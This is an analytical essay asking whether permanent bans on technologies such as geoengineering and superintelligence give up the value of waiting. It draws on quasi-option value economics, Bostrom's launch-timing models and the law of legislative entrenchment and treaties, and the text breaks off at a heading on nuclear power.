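# Do permanent technology bans deny future generations the option that waiting is meant to preserve?

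## What waiting is supposed to preserve

Some bans on developing or using a technology last until a set date or until a condition is met, and others are permanent. Scientists, legislators and campaigners have proposed both sorts for certain kinds of genetic engineering, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it) and, in 2025 and 2026, superintelligence (AI that would greatly exceed human ability across almost all domains). The effects of these technologies may be hard to reverse.

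A common argument for holding such a technology back starts from an asymmetry. People cannot take the technology back if they release it and it turns out badly, but if they wait and it turns out to have been safe, they have lost some time and can still release it, knowing more than they did before. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, made the same point about pollution. A society can lift its pollution controls if it later learns that the ecosystem was in no danger, but it cannot undo the ecosystem's collapse by imposing controls afterwards.

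The argument for waiting is that it keeps a choice open, which makes it an odd argument for a permanent ban. People who pass a permanent ban mean to settle the matter for everyone who comes after them.

Some supporters of bans can ignore this difficulty. SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, an explainer on proposals to restrict solar geoengineering, says that people usually support a ban because they think the activity is morally impermissible or its risks are unacceptable. Someone who firmly holds either view can support a ban without expecting to learn anything later. The difficulty remains for those who argue for waiting because release is irreversible, and then ask for a permanent ban.

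### Release, permanent bans and moratoria

Release here means putting a technology into the world in a way that nobody can later undo. That irreversibility is an assumption. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post on this style of reasoning, points out that reversibility is in practice a matter of degree, since some effects fade once people stop sustaining them and others can be reversed with effort. The argument for waiting is much weaker where a release can be undone.

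A permanent ban is a prohibition with no end date and no built-in procedure for lifting it, though a legislature may still be able to repeal it through ordinary legislation. A moratorium, or pause, is a prohibition that its makers intend to end on a set date or when some condition is met.

The moratorium on recombinant DNA is an example of waiting that went well. In 1974 researchers agreed to stop certain experiments with this technique, which combines genetic material from different species. The pause left open the choice of whether to proceed, and a year later scientists met at Asilomar in California, judged the risks manageable and lifted the moratorium under strict guidelines.

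The International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering, which a group of academics proposed in 2022, is harder to classify. Governments that signed it would rule out public research funding, outdoor experiments, patents and deployment. Its proponents write that the agreement's duration would remain open to political debate. SRM360 still counts it as a ban, because the proposal contains no pathway for lifting the prohibition and centers on a mutual promise not to develop or deploy the technology in future. That seems right, since politicians can debate the duration of any law, and being open to debate does not give this agreement a procedure for ending.

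### What economists mean by the value of waiting

Economists formalised the argument for waiting in the 1970s, mostly with wild land in mind. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied how uncertainty about environmental costs should affect a decision to develop. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently reached a similar result and named it the irreversibility effect. Economists now usually use Arrow and Fisher's term, quasi-option value, which means the extra value of keeping a choice open because one can learn more before making it.

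The standard case is a tract of wilderness that a government could develop or leave alone. Developing the land now is a final decision, but if the government waits, it can decide again later, when somebody may have discovered what the land is good for. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, give the example of a wild perennial grass related to corn, which was discovered in a remote part of Mexico that was due for development. If the development had come first, the grass would have been lost before anyone knew about it. Farmers replant ordinary corn every year, so a successful perennial hybrid might save American growers about $4 billion annually, though Fisher and Krutilla call this figure highly conjectural.

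A conventional cost-benefit analysis tends to miss this. The analyst replaces each uncertain quantity with its average and compares the totals, as if whoever decides later will know no more than the analyst does now. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines quasi-option value as the difference between two ways of valuing the decision to hold back. In one, the decision-maker will learn the truth before choosing again. In the other, the decision-maker will choose again but will have learned nothing. With E for an average weighted by probability, and with both options valued from the second period on, the definition comes to this:

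quasi-option value = E[max(release, hold back)] − max(E[release], E[hold back])

The two terms differ only in the order of operations. Someone who learns before choosing can pick the better option in each possible case, with the average taken afterwards, while someone who learns nothing has to average each option across the cases first and then pick once. Picking case by case can never do worse than picking once, so quasi-option value is never negative.

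This value can easily be zero, though. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, lists three things that must all be present: uncertainty about the outcome, an irreversible act, and a chance to learn more by waiting. The new information also has to arrive before the later decision.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers and leaves out discounting, a technology has a 0.8 chance of being good and a 0.2 chance of being bad. Releasing it is worth 100 if it is good and −300 if it is bad. It can be released in either of two periods, and releasing it in the first adds 10 in either case because people have it sooner. Never releasing it is worth 0.

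| Choice | Calculation | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 + 10 | 30 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then decide | the larger of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 and 0 | 20 |
| Wait, learn which it is, then decide | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 | 80 |

Quasi-option value is 80 − 20 = 60. A decision-maker who overlooks learning compares 30 with 20 and releases the technology now, but would wait if they took learning into account, because the comparison would then be 30 with 80.

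All of the 60 comes from the one case in five where the technology is bad. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, describes the quantity as an expected loss, counting only the cases in which the decision-maker would reverse the decision if possible. Here that is 0.2 × 300 = 60. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a shadow tax on development. If 60 is subtracted from the value of immediate release, even a decision-maker who overlooks learning will wait. The break-even point is also 60, so releasing now would be the better choice only if early release added more than that, instead of 10.

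The quasi-option value of 60 differs from the option value that Dixit and Pindyck developed for business investment. Theirs would be 50 here, which is the 80 from waiting minus the 30 from the best choice open to someone who must decide now or never. In Traeger's account, quasi-option value is the value of learning to someone who waits, and the Dixit-Pindyck value is the net gain from postponing a decision when more information will arrive.

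The case for waiting depends on all three conditions. If everyone already knew that the technology was good, waiting would only forfeit the 10. Uncertainty justifies waiting only if resolving it could change the decision. If the bad outcome were worth +5 instead of −300, people would release the technology whatever they learned, so the learning would be worth nothing.

Now suppose that people could withdraw the technology at the start of the second period, before the harm occurred. Releasing now would then be worth 90, which is the early 10 plus the 80 that waiting yields, so waiting would be worth 10 less. The argument for waiting therefore depends heavily on the claim that release is irreversible, and anyone who doubts that claim about a particular technology has reason to doubt the case for waiting on it.

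Waiting is worth less if the answer might not arrive before the second decision. Its value is 20 plus 60 times the chance that the answer arrives in time, so it beats immediate release only when that chance is above one in six. At one in ten, waiting is worth 26, and immediate release is the better choice.

### Limits of the argument

A positive quasi-option value is not enough to decide what to do. The economist Freeman, who criticised the concept in 1984, thought the value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused quasi-option value with the overall advantage of preservation, which can be negative. Arrow and Fisher had warned that irreversibility is not a sufficient reason to refrain from an act. It lowers the act's benefits, but we still have to weigh them against the costs.

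Impatience can make investing now better than waiting. In one of Traeger's examples, an investment costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with even odds. Investing now is worth 1 on average. Waiting to learn the return avoids the loss but delays the gain, so it is better only if a unit of benefit in the next period is worth more than two-thirds of a unit today.

A more serious complication, especially for technologies, is that people may have to develop something to learn about it. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad, considered the opposite case, in which people learn about development only by developing. For example, an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some development, but they add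 that the main uncertainty in conservation is usually about what preservation is worth, which people learn through research. A biologist can test a plant's medicinal properties without clearing its habitat.

Which of these a new technology resembles is an empirical question. In the worked example, if nobody can learn anything without releasing the technology, the value of waiting falls back to 20, below the 30 from release. But after a full and irreversible release, nobody would have any use for the knowledge. Learning by doing therefore supports a trial small enough to leave the main decision open, where such a trial is possible.

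Using a technology is sometimes a poor way to learn about its effects. Fisher and Krutilla note that people can divide land into parcels and experiment on one of them, but they cannot do this with the atmosphere. They also note that the chlorofluorocarbons in a refrigerator escape mostly after its owner has scrapped it. The skin cancers that follow damage to the ozone layer come later still, so people who used these gases to learn about their effects would find out long after the knowledge could help.

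The results are also simplest when the choice is all or nothing. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) found that some of the conclusions must be modified when development can take any level between none and full. The main conclusion is that a decision-maker who expects to learn develops less at first. Graham-Tomasi showed that this still holds if each further unit of development or preservation brings a smaller benefit than the one before. The simple version fits release fairly well, because release, as defined here, is close to all or nothing. It would fit less well for a technology that people could introduce in small steps.

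Waiting may do irreversible damage. The OECD chapter discusses whether governments should put off controlling global warming until the science improves. Money sunk into controls can't be recovered, but the warming that happens in the meantime can't be reversed either, and an analyst has to count both losses. Delaying a technology that could prevent permanent harm raises the same problem. The worked example includes no such harm, which makes waiting look less harmful than it sometimes is.

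There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD chapter reports a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation. Corrigan and colleagues surveyed 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, and estimated the cost of committing before learning at more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. Neither result is much of a guide to a technology with worldwide effects.

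### Who makes the second decision

The 80 in the worked example depends on somebody receiving the information in the second period, then releasing the technology if it is good and refusing it if it is bad. The economists build this assumption into their equations without arguing for it. Fisher and Hanemann assume that the decision-maker chooses the second-period level of development optimally, given what happened in the first. Traeger has a single decision-maker throughout, who waits, learns and then acts.

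That is harmless when a company puts off building a factory for a year. When a society holds back a technology for several decades, its successors, the people who hold power after those who made the ban, make the second decision. For waiting to be worth 80, they must be free to choose either way; a prohibition they could not lift would leave them with 0 whatever they learned. They must also be able to act on their choice, which takes people who still understand the technology well enough to judge and build it. And they must be competent, since better information is of little use to people who misread it or have worse aims than those who waited on their behalf.

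Fisher and Krutilla come closest to stating the part about freedom. They compare two uses of the geysers at Yellowstone National Park. A power company that drew off the superheated water would eventually stop the eruptions, and nobody could restore them. Keeping the land as a park leaves the choice open, "since legislation can be repealed if necessary". They could assume that repeal was possible because they were writing about an ordinary statute, and only the physical constraint worried them. People who write a permanent ban hope that nobody will ever repeal it, and the better they succeed, the less of the 80 they leave to anyone else.

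## How a permanent ban changes the calculation

The worked example compared releasing a technology now with waiting to learn whether it is good. A permanent ban is a third choice. Suppose first that nobody can ever lift the ban, which makes it worth 0.

Waiting was worth 80 and immediate release 30. Choosing release instead of waiting gives up 50, and choosing the ban gives up 80. The ban is the worse mistake with these numbers, but release becomes the worse mistake if the bad outcome is bad enough.

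| Choice | Harm of 300 | Harm of 450 | Harm of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 30 | 0 | −510 |
| Ban forever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn which it is, then decide | 80 | 80 | 80 |

With a harm of 3,000, releasing now is 590 worse than waiting, while the ban is still 80 worse. Releasing now and banning are equally bad at a harm of 450.

### The general result

Let B be the net value of having the technology from the second period on, which may be positive or negative, and let b be the extra benefit of having it early. Waiting is worth E[max(B, 0)], because people who have learned the truth will use the technology only if B is positive. Releasing now is worth E[B] + b, and the ban is worth 0. Compared with waiting, the two irreversible choices cost:

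permanent ban: E[max(B, 0)]

release now: E[max(B, 0)] − E[B] − b = E[max(−B, 0)] − b

The second line simplifies because max(B, 0) − B is zero when the technology is good and equals the size of the harm when it is bad. The expected loss from a ban is the expected upside, and the expected loss from release is the expected downside minus the early benefit. In the example, the loss is 0.8 × 100 = 80 for a ban and 0.2 × 300 − 10 = 50 for release.

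Releasing a technology and permanently banning it both destroy the option completely, because nobody could later withdraw the technology or lift the ban, whatever they had learned by then. The two choices differ in how much is lost, which depends on the stakes on each side. Irreversibility alone therefore gives no reason to prefer a permanent ban to release.

Quasi-option value also gives no reason to prefer a permanent ban to release, since nobody can act on what they learn after either one. To choose between them, a decision-maker only needs to know whether E[B] + b is above or below zero, which is the conventional comparison of averages that economists introduced quasi-option value to correct. The ban beats release if the chance of a bad outcome is above 27.5% with a harm of 300, or above about 3.5% with a harm of 3,000. Someone may have good grounds for supporting a ban on a particular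 technology on this basis, but their argument no longer rests on the value of keeping a choice open.

The conflict is even sharper for the technologies that people most want to ban. Quasi-option value is always the smaller of the expected upside and the expected downside. It was 60, the expected downside, when the harm was 300, but it is 80, the expected upside, when the harm is 3,000. At that level of harm, people who learned nothing would refuse the technology, so learning helps them only if it reveals that the technology is good. So whenever a technology looks bad on average, a ban that can never be lifted loses exactly the quasi-option value.

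The expected loss from a ban depends on both the size of the possible benefit and its probability. If the chance of a good outcome were 1% instead of 80%, the expected loss would fall from 80 to 1, and hardly anyone would object to the ban on those grounds. But a 1% chance of a benefit of 10,000 has an expected value of 100, which is more than the 80 in the example.

The size of the harm does not affect how the ban compares with waiting. People who wait and learn that the technology is bad will leave it alone, whether the harm would have been 300 or 3,000. A larger harm can make a permanent ban much better than release, but it cannot make the ban better than waiting unless successors might lift a restriction by mistake.

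### A ban that successors may lift

A permanent ban can be worth more than 0, since a legislature may be able to repeal it. Let s be the share of the expected upside that survives the ban. This share equals the chance that successors repeal the ban when repeal is warranted, multiplied by the chance that they can still use the technology afterward. The ban is then worth s × E[max(B, 0)].

If the first chance is 0.5 and the second is 0.6, s is 0.3, so the ban keeps 24 of the 80 and loses 56. With a harm of 300, release is worth 30, which makes the ban slightly worse; the ban is better only when s is above 0.375. With a harm of 3,000, the ban is far better than release even if s is zero. The chance of repeal can therefore determine whether a ban is better than release when the stakes on the two sides are similar. When the harm is catastrophic, the ban is better whatever the chance of repeal,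 but that chance still determines how much of the 80 reaches successors.

Since s is a product, improving one factor has limited effect while the other is low. A perfect repeal procedure would raise the value of this ban from 24 to only 48, because in four cases out of ten nobody could build or use the technology when the ban ended.

The same calculation applies to a moratorium. Its makers intend it to end, but it won't if a legislature extends the deadline every time it approaches. A moratorium may also never end if it lasts until scientists show that the technology is safe but forbids the experiments they would need to show it. A moratorium that nobody lifts is worth 0, like the unliftable ban, and one with an s of 0.3 is worth 24. A permanent ban that a legislature would readily repeal therefore preserves more of the option than a moratorium that it would renew out of habit.

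Multiplying the two chances is exact only if the second figure is the chance that people can use the technology if they have repealed the ban. If 0.6 is instead the chance across all cases, the answer depends on how repeal and the ability to use the technology are correlated. Both could happen as rarely as one time in ten or as often as one in two, so the ban could be worth anything from 8 to 40. The higher part of that range seems more likely to me than the lower only if the people who keep the skill alive also campaign for repeal.

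That link is plausible, because researchers and companies that still understand a technology have the most reason to ask for its return, and a long ban reduces both their number and their influence. Successors will probably press harder for repeal if they discover that a banned technology would save many lives than if it would be a small convenience, so a single average for s may understate what survives. Delay has the opposite effect, because if repeal comes thirty years after the evidence, the formula still includes thirty years of benefits that people have lost.

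### When precaution also sinks costs

In the example so far, holding a technology back costs nothing. In practice, companies write off equipment and governments pay inspectors, and neither gets the money back. If holding the technology back costs 20, waiting is worth 60 instead of 80. Waiting remains better than release until the cost reaches 50, so the most anyone should pay to avoid release is the difference between what waiting is worth when it is free and what release is worth.

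Environmental economists have studied this problem, in which both choices can have irreversible consequences. In *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy* (2000) and *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001), Pindyck asked when a government should adopt a policy. The later paper's main model includes both losses that the OECD chapter described, irreversible environmental damage and the policy's sunk costs. Sims and Finnoff write in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (2014) that irreversible damage can lead to more conservationist policies and sunk costs to less conservationist ones. When both are present, the right response depends on an environmental threshold and an economic one.

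Suppose emission controls cost a government 40 whenever it adopts them, and it cannot recover the money. There is an even chance that the climate is sensitive enough to make the controls necessary, and the government will know in ten years. If it waits, it saves 40 in the half of cases where the controls were unnecessary. In the other half, it still pays the 40 and also suffers any lasting damage from the ten years of delay. Waiting is therefore better if that damage is below 40, and acting now is better if it is above 40. Both cases involve uncertainty and irreversibility, so these alone do not settle whether to wait.

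Viscusi (1988), in *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, treated protection itself as the irreversible investment. In that case, a government should usually protect less at first than a myopic decision-maker would, the reverse of Arrow and Fisher's conclusion. Viscusi also found exceptions. For example, if adding to the investment later carries a fixed cost, the best policy may be larger than the myopic one, smaller than it, or the same size.

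A government that adopts unnecessary emission controls loses the money it has spent, but it can stop spending more. A permanent ban cannot be lifted, so people keep losing the technology's benefits even after they learn that it was safe.

### Sunstein on irreversible precautions

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, since time runs in one direction. If a government delays an Alaskan oil project for five years, nobody will ever have that oil during those five years, so even a short moratorium causes an irreversible loss. Sunstein therefore agrees with Arrow and Fisher that irreversibility is not enough to justify precaution, and adds that the change must also be for the worse and large enough to matter.

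His main objection to a simple precautionary rule is that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Efforts to cut fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which could also do irreversible harm. American courts have met the same problem in disputes over forests. Some courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable and that they should stop the activity causing it, except where stopping it would also do irreparable environmental harm. For instance, if closing a logging road kept crews from removing diseased trees, infection could spread through the forest.

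Sunstein applies the point to climate change. He cites the judge Richard Posner, who argued that cutting emissions now buys an option to slow warming later at a lower cost. Others he cites concluded from the same uncertainty that governments should invest less for now, because they cannot recover the investment. After weighing the losses on both sides, Sunstein sees good reason to believe that the irreversible losses from climate change justify the irreversible costs of reducing emissions, but he allows that the balance could differ for another problem.

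He does give reasons for extra caution when the harm might be catastrophic. Permanence makes a large harm more serious, so people should take stronger precautions against damage they cannot repair than against damage they can repair at some expense. Even an unlikely catastrophe can dominate an assessment, and strong early measures may leave people able to respond if the damage turns out to be at the high end of the range. Money also cannot replace some losses, such as the extinction of a species.

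These reasons support giving up a great deal to avoid release in the case where the harm is 3,000. They give less support to a permanent ban, because a temporary one avoids the same catastrophe while people learn. The argument about irreplaceable losses also applies to both sides, as Sunstein says of precautions generally. People who die of a disease that a banned technology would have cured are as irreplaceable as the species.

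Sunstein's discussion of court injunctions offers a good model of a temporary hold. The National Environmental Policy Act requires American agencies to study a project's environmental effects before deciding on it. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, argued that courts should often halt a project when an agency has skipped the study, because officials seldom tear down something that is nearly finished. The halt keeps the decision open until the study is ready, after which the agency may go ahead. A permanent ban would make the study pointless, because the agency could not go ahead whatever the study found.

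The drawbacks of keeping a choice open may fall on people who did not ask for it. Sunstein notes that some risks of genetic engineering are irreversible, but that poor nations are likely to receive most of its benefits. He also reports the argument that expensive precautions should be delayed because later generations will probably be richer and better informed, and so better able to handle their own problems. That argument counts against costly emission controls today, but also against permanent bans, which would stop those later generations from using what they know.

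### The cost of never launching superintelligence

The most detailed attempt to estimate what would be lost by never using a particular technology concerns superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player who declines to play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the aging that kill most of them.

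His first model allows only two choices, launching now or never. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If a launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance that it goes badly, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

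which holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the assumed gain. If a successful launch extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, it would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

The first figure is so high because each person gains 1,360 years in a good outcome but loses only 40 in a bad one, even though Bostrom's bad outcome is the worst possible for the people in the model. If x is the probability of a bad outcome, a permanent ban forgoes an expected 1,360 × (1 − x) years per person, while launching now loses an expected 40 × x. The two are equal when x is about 97%.

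The 97% does not show that anyone should launch now, because comparing release with a permanent ban leaves out the option of waiting. Bostrom's second model adds the choice of when to launch. In it, about one person in 40 dies each year before launch, while safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion annually. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year's research improves people's chances by more than a year's ordinary deaths reduce them. If the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, another year raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, so waiting is well worth it. Once the risk has fallen to about 19%, another year's research gains too little to make up for the deaths.

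The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for a decision-maker who counts later years of life as much as earlier ones.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
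| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

Never launching is best only when the risk is extreme and research does not reduce it. But if people care less about the distant future and discount it at 3% a year, never launching becomes best at an initial risk of 50% if research makes no progress, and the 14.3-year wait in the table becomes 75.8 years. These waits shorten again if life after a launch would be much better as well as longer.

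Bostrom's later models assume, but do not establish, that researchers would learn faster once they had a working system to study. They also assume that the system would stay under control while researchers studied it. On these assumptions, Bostrom suggests that the best course may be to develop the system quickly and then pause before deploying it widely, often for months or a few years. Freeman raised the same problem of learning by developing in the case of wild land. If Bostrom is right about where the learning comes from, a ban that stops development would also slow the research that could justify lifting it.

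One version of Bostrom's model adds safety tests. The decision-maker starts without knowing how dangerous the system is, then launches early if it keeps passing or waits longer if it keeps failing. In one scenario the tests lengthened the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5, and in another they shortened it from 6.3 years to 4.2. The tests improved the expected result in both scenarios. Bostrom adds that they are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A ban that cannot be lifted would prevent them from doing so.

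### Objections to Bostrom's models

The models' main limitation is that they count only people now alive. Bostrom deliberately left the interests of future generations for other work, noting that even very long delays could be best for them if delay lowered the risk of extinction. Including them could greatly change the 97% threshold. Suppose that extinction also prevented later lives worth 100,000 years for each person now alive, and that humanity would otherwise survive. The loss in the bad case would rise from 40 years to 100,040, and the threshold would fall to about 1.3%. Later generations could also gain from a successful launch, which would raise the threshold again, so counting them does not automatically favor a ban. But a model that leaves them out cannot measure what a ban would take from them.

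Adding up years of life may also be the wrong way to judge the gamble. Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately, so he tests a version of the calculation in which extra years matter less to people who already have many. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best choice in that version is to wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 20.6% chance of killing everyone. Anyone who finds that result unacceptable has a reason to reject the measure itself, whatever figures are used.

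The comparison with surgery is weaker than it appears because a patient accepts a risk to their own life, whereas whoever launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who would refuse it. Bostrom recognises that the old and the sick gain more from an early launch, while the young have more time to wait. He argues that giving priority to the worst off favours launching sooner, but this does not answer the objection about consent.

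The case for hurrying would also be weaker if ordinary medicine greatly reduced mortality without superintelligence, because far fewer people would die during the wait. In one scenario with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause before deployment lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 years when mortality falls to the level expected after a launch, and to 14.9 years if the decision-maker also discounts the future only slightly.

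These objections weaken the case for an early launch more than they weaken the case against a permanent ban. Several of them are reasons to wait longer, and in Bostrom's timing models the best choice is to launch eventually, apart from extreme risks and assumptions under which research achieves nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom reads them as wanting humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. On that reading, their proposal depends on later generations being able to end the treaty.

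Bostrom doubts that a pause would reliably end. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists a pause that "calcifies into a de facto permaban" among the ways a pause could go wrong, though he says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. He thinks this is least likely when a leading company delays on its own, because the pause expires once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should, especially if it grew out of a political movement that stigmatised the technology. An international prohibition carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, since tight worldwide enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue. The enforcement that makes a ban effective at preventing release could therefore also lower s.

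## How firmly law can bind successors

Supporters of a permanent ban argue that it does not destroy the option to decide later, because a legislature can repeal the ban, while nobody can recall a technology after its release. If they are right, unliftable bans like the one in the worked example almost never exist in practice, and real bans leave successors much of the 80.

The reply is correct about what most legal systems permit. But s, the share of the upside that survives a ban, depends on whether successors actually repeal the ban when they should. That depends partly on the form of law the ban's makers choose.

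### Ordinary statutes

An ordinary statute binds successors least. Under a long-standing rule of English and American law, a legislature cannot bind the legislatures that follow it. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone reasoned that only a superior could bind a legislature, and that a legislature has no superior on earth. So when two statutes conflict and no interpretation can reconcile them, the later one prevails.

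Under this rule, calling a statute permanent makes no legal difference. In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) cite an Ohio law that "permanently established" the town of Canfield as the seat of Mahoning County. The Supreme Court held in 1879 that the law could not bind a later legislature. If Congress permanently banned a technology by ordinary statute, the next Congress could lift the ban with an ordinary bill.

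Contracts are an exception to the rule that one legislature cannot bind its successors. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court discussed the rule at length but still held that the government had breached its contracts with several financial institutions. A legislature that wanted a ban to last could therefore sign contracts that would make repeal expensive.

Legislative procedure can also make repeal harder than the doctrine suggests. The US Senate normally needs three-fifths of its members to end a debate, so 41 senators can keep a ban that 59 want to lift. In *Trammeling and Trenching*, an undergraduate thesis on the doctrine, Bruce (2008) argues that this is not true entrenchment, because the Senate decided in 1975, by 51 votes to 42, that a simple majority could close debate on a rule change. A majority could therefore remove the obstacle, but it would have to care enough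 about the ban to change how the Senate handles other bills too.

### Can a legislature require a supermajority?

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary law. Posner and Vermeule argue that American legislatures should be free to entrench rules by statute, provided the statutes are otherwise constitutional. Their example is a law that bans bicycles from a park and allows repeal only by a two-thirds majority.

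One objection is that a later majority could first repeal the two-thirds requirement and then repeal the prohibition. Posner and Vermeule answer that the requirement can also apply to its own repeal. Another objection is that a later majority could get around the law without repealing it, for example by ordering the police to ignore cyclists or by closing the park and reopening it as a "recreational area". Posner and Vermeule reply that people also try to evade tax law and the Constitution, and that courts and officials already have to judge when an evasion amounts to a breach.

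Posner and Vermeule's positive case for entrenchment rests largely on commitment and predictability. A government may be able to borrow more cheaply if its lenders know that a future majority cannot easily repudiate the debt. Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, describes the same benefit but notes that entrenchment also frustrates democratic majorities. Posner and Vermeule add that ordinary law already balances stability and flexibility, because statutes do not expire by themselves but can be repealed. Congress can choose more flexibility by giving a law an end date, and they see no reason why it should not also be able to choose more stability.

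*Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky, 2003) is one of the critical replies. Defenders of the traditional rule appeal to the Constitution's original meaning and structure. Bruce argues from structure that nobody would need to amend the Constitution, which takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, if a simple majority could bind the future by statute. In one of his examples, a majority that expects to lose the next election bans alcohol and requires a two-thirds vote for repeal.

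The structural argument seems strong against entrenchment by a bare majority, because that majority would hold its successors to a requirement it never had to meet itself. The argument is weaker when a law needs the same large majority to pass as to repeal. Even Posner and Vermeule claim only that a later legislature would act illegally if it ignored an entrenched statute. They take no position on whether courts should stop that legislature.

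The best example of a supermajority rule protecting a prohibition is the International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) recounts how the commission voted in 1982 to set all commercial catch limits to zero. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions. The commission needed a three-quarters majority to impose the moratorium and needs the same majority to lift it, so just over a quarter of the votes can keep it in place even if whaling states win a clear majority.

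### Constitutional provisions and eternity clauses

Ordinary legislation cannot override a ban in a constitution. Austria's constitutional law has banned nuclear power stations since 1999, and the Swiss constitution bans human cloning. Successors can still remove such bans if enough of them agree. Americans banned alcohol in their Constitution in 1919 and repealed the ban in 1933. But 13 of the 50 states can block an amendment, so a constitutional ban could last long after most people had turned against it.

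Some constitutions also contain eternity clauses, which forbid amending particular provisions. Friedman, in *Dead Hand Constitutionalism*, cites Germany, which adopted one after the Nazi dictatorship, and Turkey, where the clause protects the secular character of the state. A technology ban with this protection would come closest to the ban that was worth 0.

Even eternity clauses do not always hold. The Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to a single four-year term and prohibited any amendment of that limit. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya proposed a referendum on calling an assembly to write a new constitution. Courts ruled the referendum illegal, so he ordered an "opinion poll" instead. The Supreme Court then issued a warrant for his arrest, and soldiers flew him to Costa Rica. In 2015 the same court set the term limit aside, and in 2017 President Juan Orlando Hernández won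 a second term.

Judges can also make a constitution harder to change than its text suggests. India's constitution allowed Parliament to amend any provision, but in 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that Parliament could not alter the constitution's "basic structure". People who write a ban into a constitution cannot be sure how firmly it will bind, because later judges will decide what the text means.

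Eternity clauses can also last for centuries without trouble. Under the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, and Friedman finds that the rule has caused almost no dispute. He thinks such clauses are most dangerous when they fix moral choices that later generations may reject. His example is the Corwin Amendment of 1861, which would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery. Too few states ratified it, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865.

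### Treaties

A treaty of unlimited duration may bind a state less tightly than the state's own constitution, because a member can often leave. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines has no end date, but it allows a member to withdraw on six months' notice. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice, citing the threat from Russia. Finland and Poland had belonged to the treaty for only 13 years.

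A state that is at war when its six-month notice period runs out remains bound by the treaty until the war ends. Ukraine, already at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the general law of treaties allows a state to leave only if the parties intended to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

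The freedom to leave is a problem for a ban on a technology with worldwide effects, because one state's departure could lead to a release that affects everyone. Suppose that 20 states belong to a treaty and each has an independent 2% chance of leaving in any year. A given member then has an 18% chance of leaving within ten years, but the chance that at least one leaves is about 98%. Easy withdrawal preserves an option, but it lets the least cautious member exercise that option for the rest.

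Strict terms may not make a ban last. In 1991 the parties to the Antarctic Treaty agreed to prohibit mining for at least fifty years, but the United States insisted on a way to withdraw. After the fifty years, a party may propose rules to permit mining. If those rules have not entered into force within three years, any party may withdraw and, two years later, start mining. Environmental groups would have preferred a complete ban. Herzog and Parson suggest that states might abandon a stronger prohibition if a valuable deposit were discovered.

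Bostrom thought an international prohibition was the kind most likely to become permanent. The landmine treaty withdrawals are some evidence against this, but that treaty imposes no penalty on states that leave. A superintelligence treaty that its members enforced against everyone, including states that had withdrawn, would be much harder to escape.

### Nuclear power

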